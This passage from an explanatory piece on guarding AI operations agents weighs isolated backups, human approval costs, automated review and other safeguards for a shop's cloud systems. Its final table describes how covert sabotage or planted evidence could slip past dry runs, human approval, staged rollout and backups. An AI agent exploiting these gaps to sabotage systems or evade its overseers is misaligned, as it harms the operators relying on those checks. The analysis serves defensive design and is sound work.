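If an agent can reach the backups, one mistake can destroy both the data and the means of recovering it. The shop should keep copies in a separate cloud account and allow the production system to add new copies but not delete old ones. No credential in production should open that account.

A backup restores only the data that existed when it was made, so with hourly copies the shop could lose almost an hour of orders to a deletion. Slow corruption is worse, because new copies include the corrupted data while the shop discards the old ones, and a patient saboteur could exploit this. The shop therefore needs to keep some copies for months and regularly restore one to check that it works.

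### When the delay is worth it

Approval requirements and narrow permissions make outages longer, and taking away an agent's tools can prevent it from repairing anything. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud operations, describes a test on a live mobile-network system in which tool access raised agents' average repair success from 10.9% to 61.1%. But a wrong repair that takes seconds can do far more damage than a slow outage.

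Suppose approval delays each repair by m minutes and each minute of outage costs c. Let h be the probability that the proposed repair would do harm, H the average cost of that harm, and a the share of harmful repairs that the approver stops. Approval is worth the delay if

a × h × H > m × c

Suppose the shop loses $200 for each minute of slow checkout and approval takes 10 minutes, so the delay costs $2,000. The next table compares this cost with the harm that approval prevents, first for a careful engineer who stops 80% of harmful repairs and then for one who stops 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. All figures except the 13.6% are invented.

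| Repair | Probability of harm | Cost of harm | Prevented by a careful approver | Prevented by a typical tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one order pod | 1% | $5,000 | $40 | $7 |
| End old database sessions | 7% | $50,000 | $2,800 | $476 |
| Delete a storage volume | 2% | $2,000,000 | $32,000 | $5,440 |

The agent should restart the pod without asking. Requiring approval before it ends database sessions saves money only if the approver checks requests carefully. Requiring approval before it deletes the volume is justified even if the approver is careless, though it would be better not to give the agent that option at all.

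A 7% chance of harm is plausible. The same review reports that DualLane, an agent in production for over a year, had a 7.1% rate of "agent-induced errors", though some of these errors may have done no harm. This figure and all the other production results in the review come from the operator that built DualLane.

An automated reviewer that stopped 89% of harmful repairs would prevent $3,115 of harm in the second row and add a delay of seconds. But the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. Ending old database sessions looks like ordinary maintenance, so the reviewer would probably stop a smaller share of those repairs.

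The calculation leaves out good repairs that an approver wrongly rejects. It also treats twenty losses of $100,000 as equivalent to one loss of $2 million, although the single large loss might close the business. When someone intends the harm, h is not a fixed rate, because an attacker or saboteur can wait for the repair where the harm would cost the most. A shop should therefore be more cautious about rare, very expensive harm than the averages suggest.

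The final table summarises how much each safeguard helps against the three sources of harm. The entries are judgements based on how the safeguards work and on the limited evidence above.

| Safeguard | The agent's own errors | Planted evidence | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, but permitted actions may be enough |
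| Fixed menu of actions | Stops extreme commands, but not a wrong choice from the menu | Stops arbitrary commands, but a false diagnosis can lead to a harmful choice | Leaves the saboteur fewer options |
| Dry run | Good for wrong targets, poor for indirect effects | Little help, because the harmful change looks intended | Little help unless software applies exactly the previewed change |
| Human approval | Good if the approver is careful and well informed | Weak if the same evidence misleads the approver | Weak if the approver relies on the agent's explanation |
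| Automated review | Catches most clear cases but can misjudge consent | Better against planted commands than false diagnoses | Catches only actions that look harmful |
| Staged rollout | Good for immediate faults, poor for shared limits | Poor for hidden security flaws | Poor for delayed damage |
| Undo | Good for settings, poor for outside effects and later writes | The same, once someone discovers the deception | The same, if the agent does not control the undo system |
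| Separate backups | Restore lost data, except recent changes | Restore lost data, but not secrecy | Restore deleted data, but slow corruption may reach the copies |
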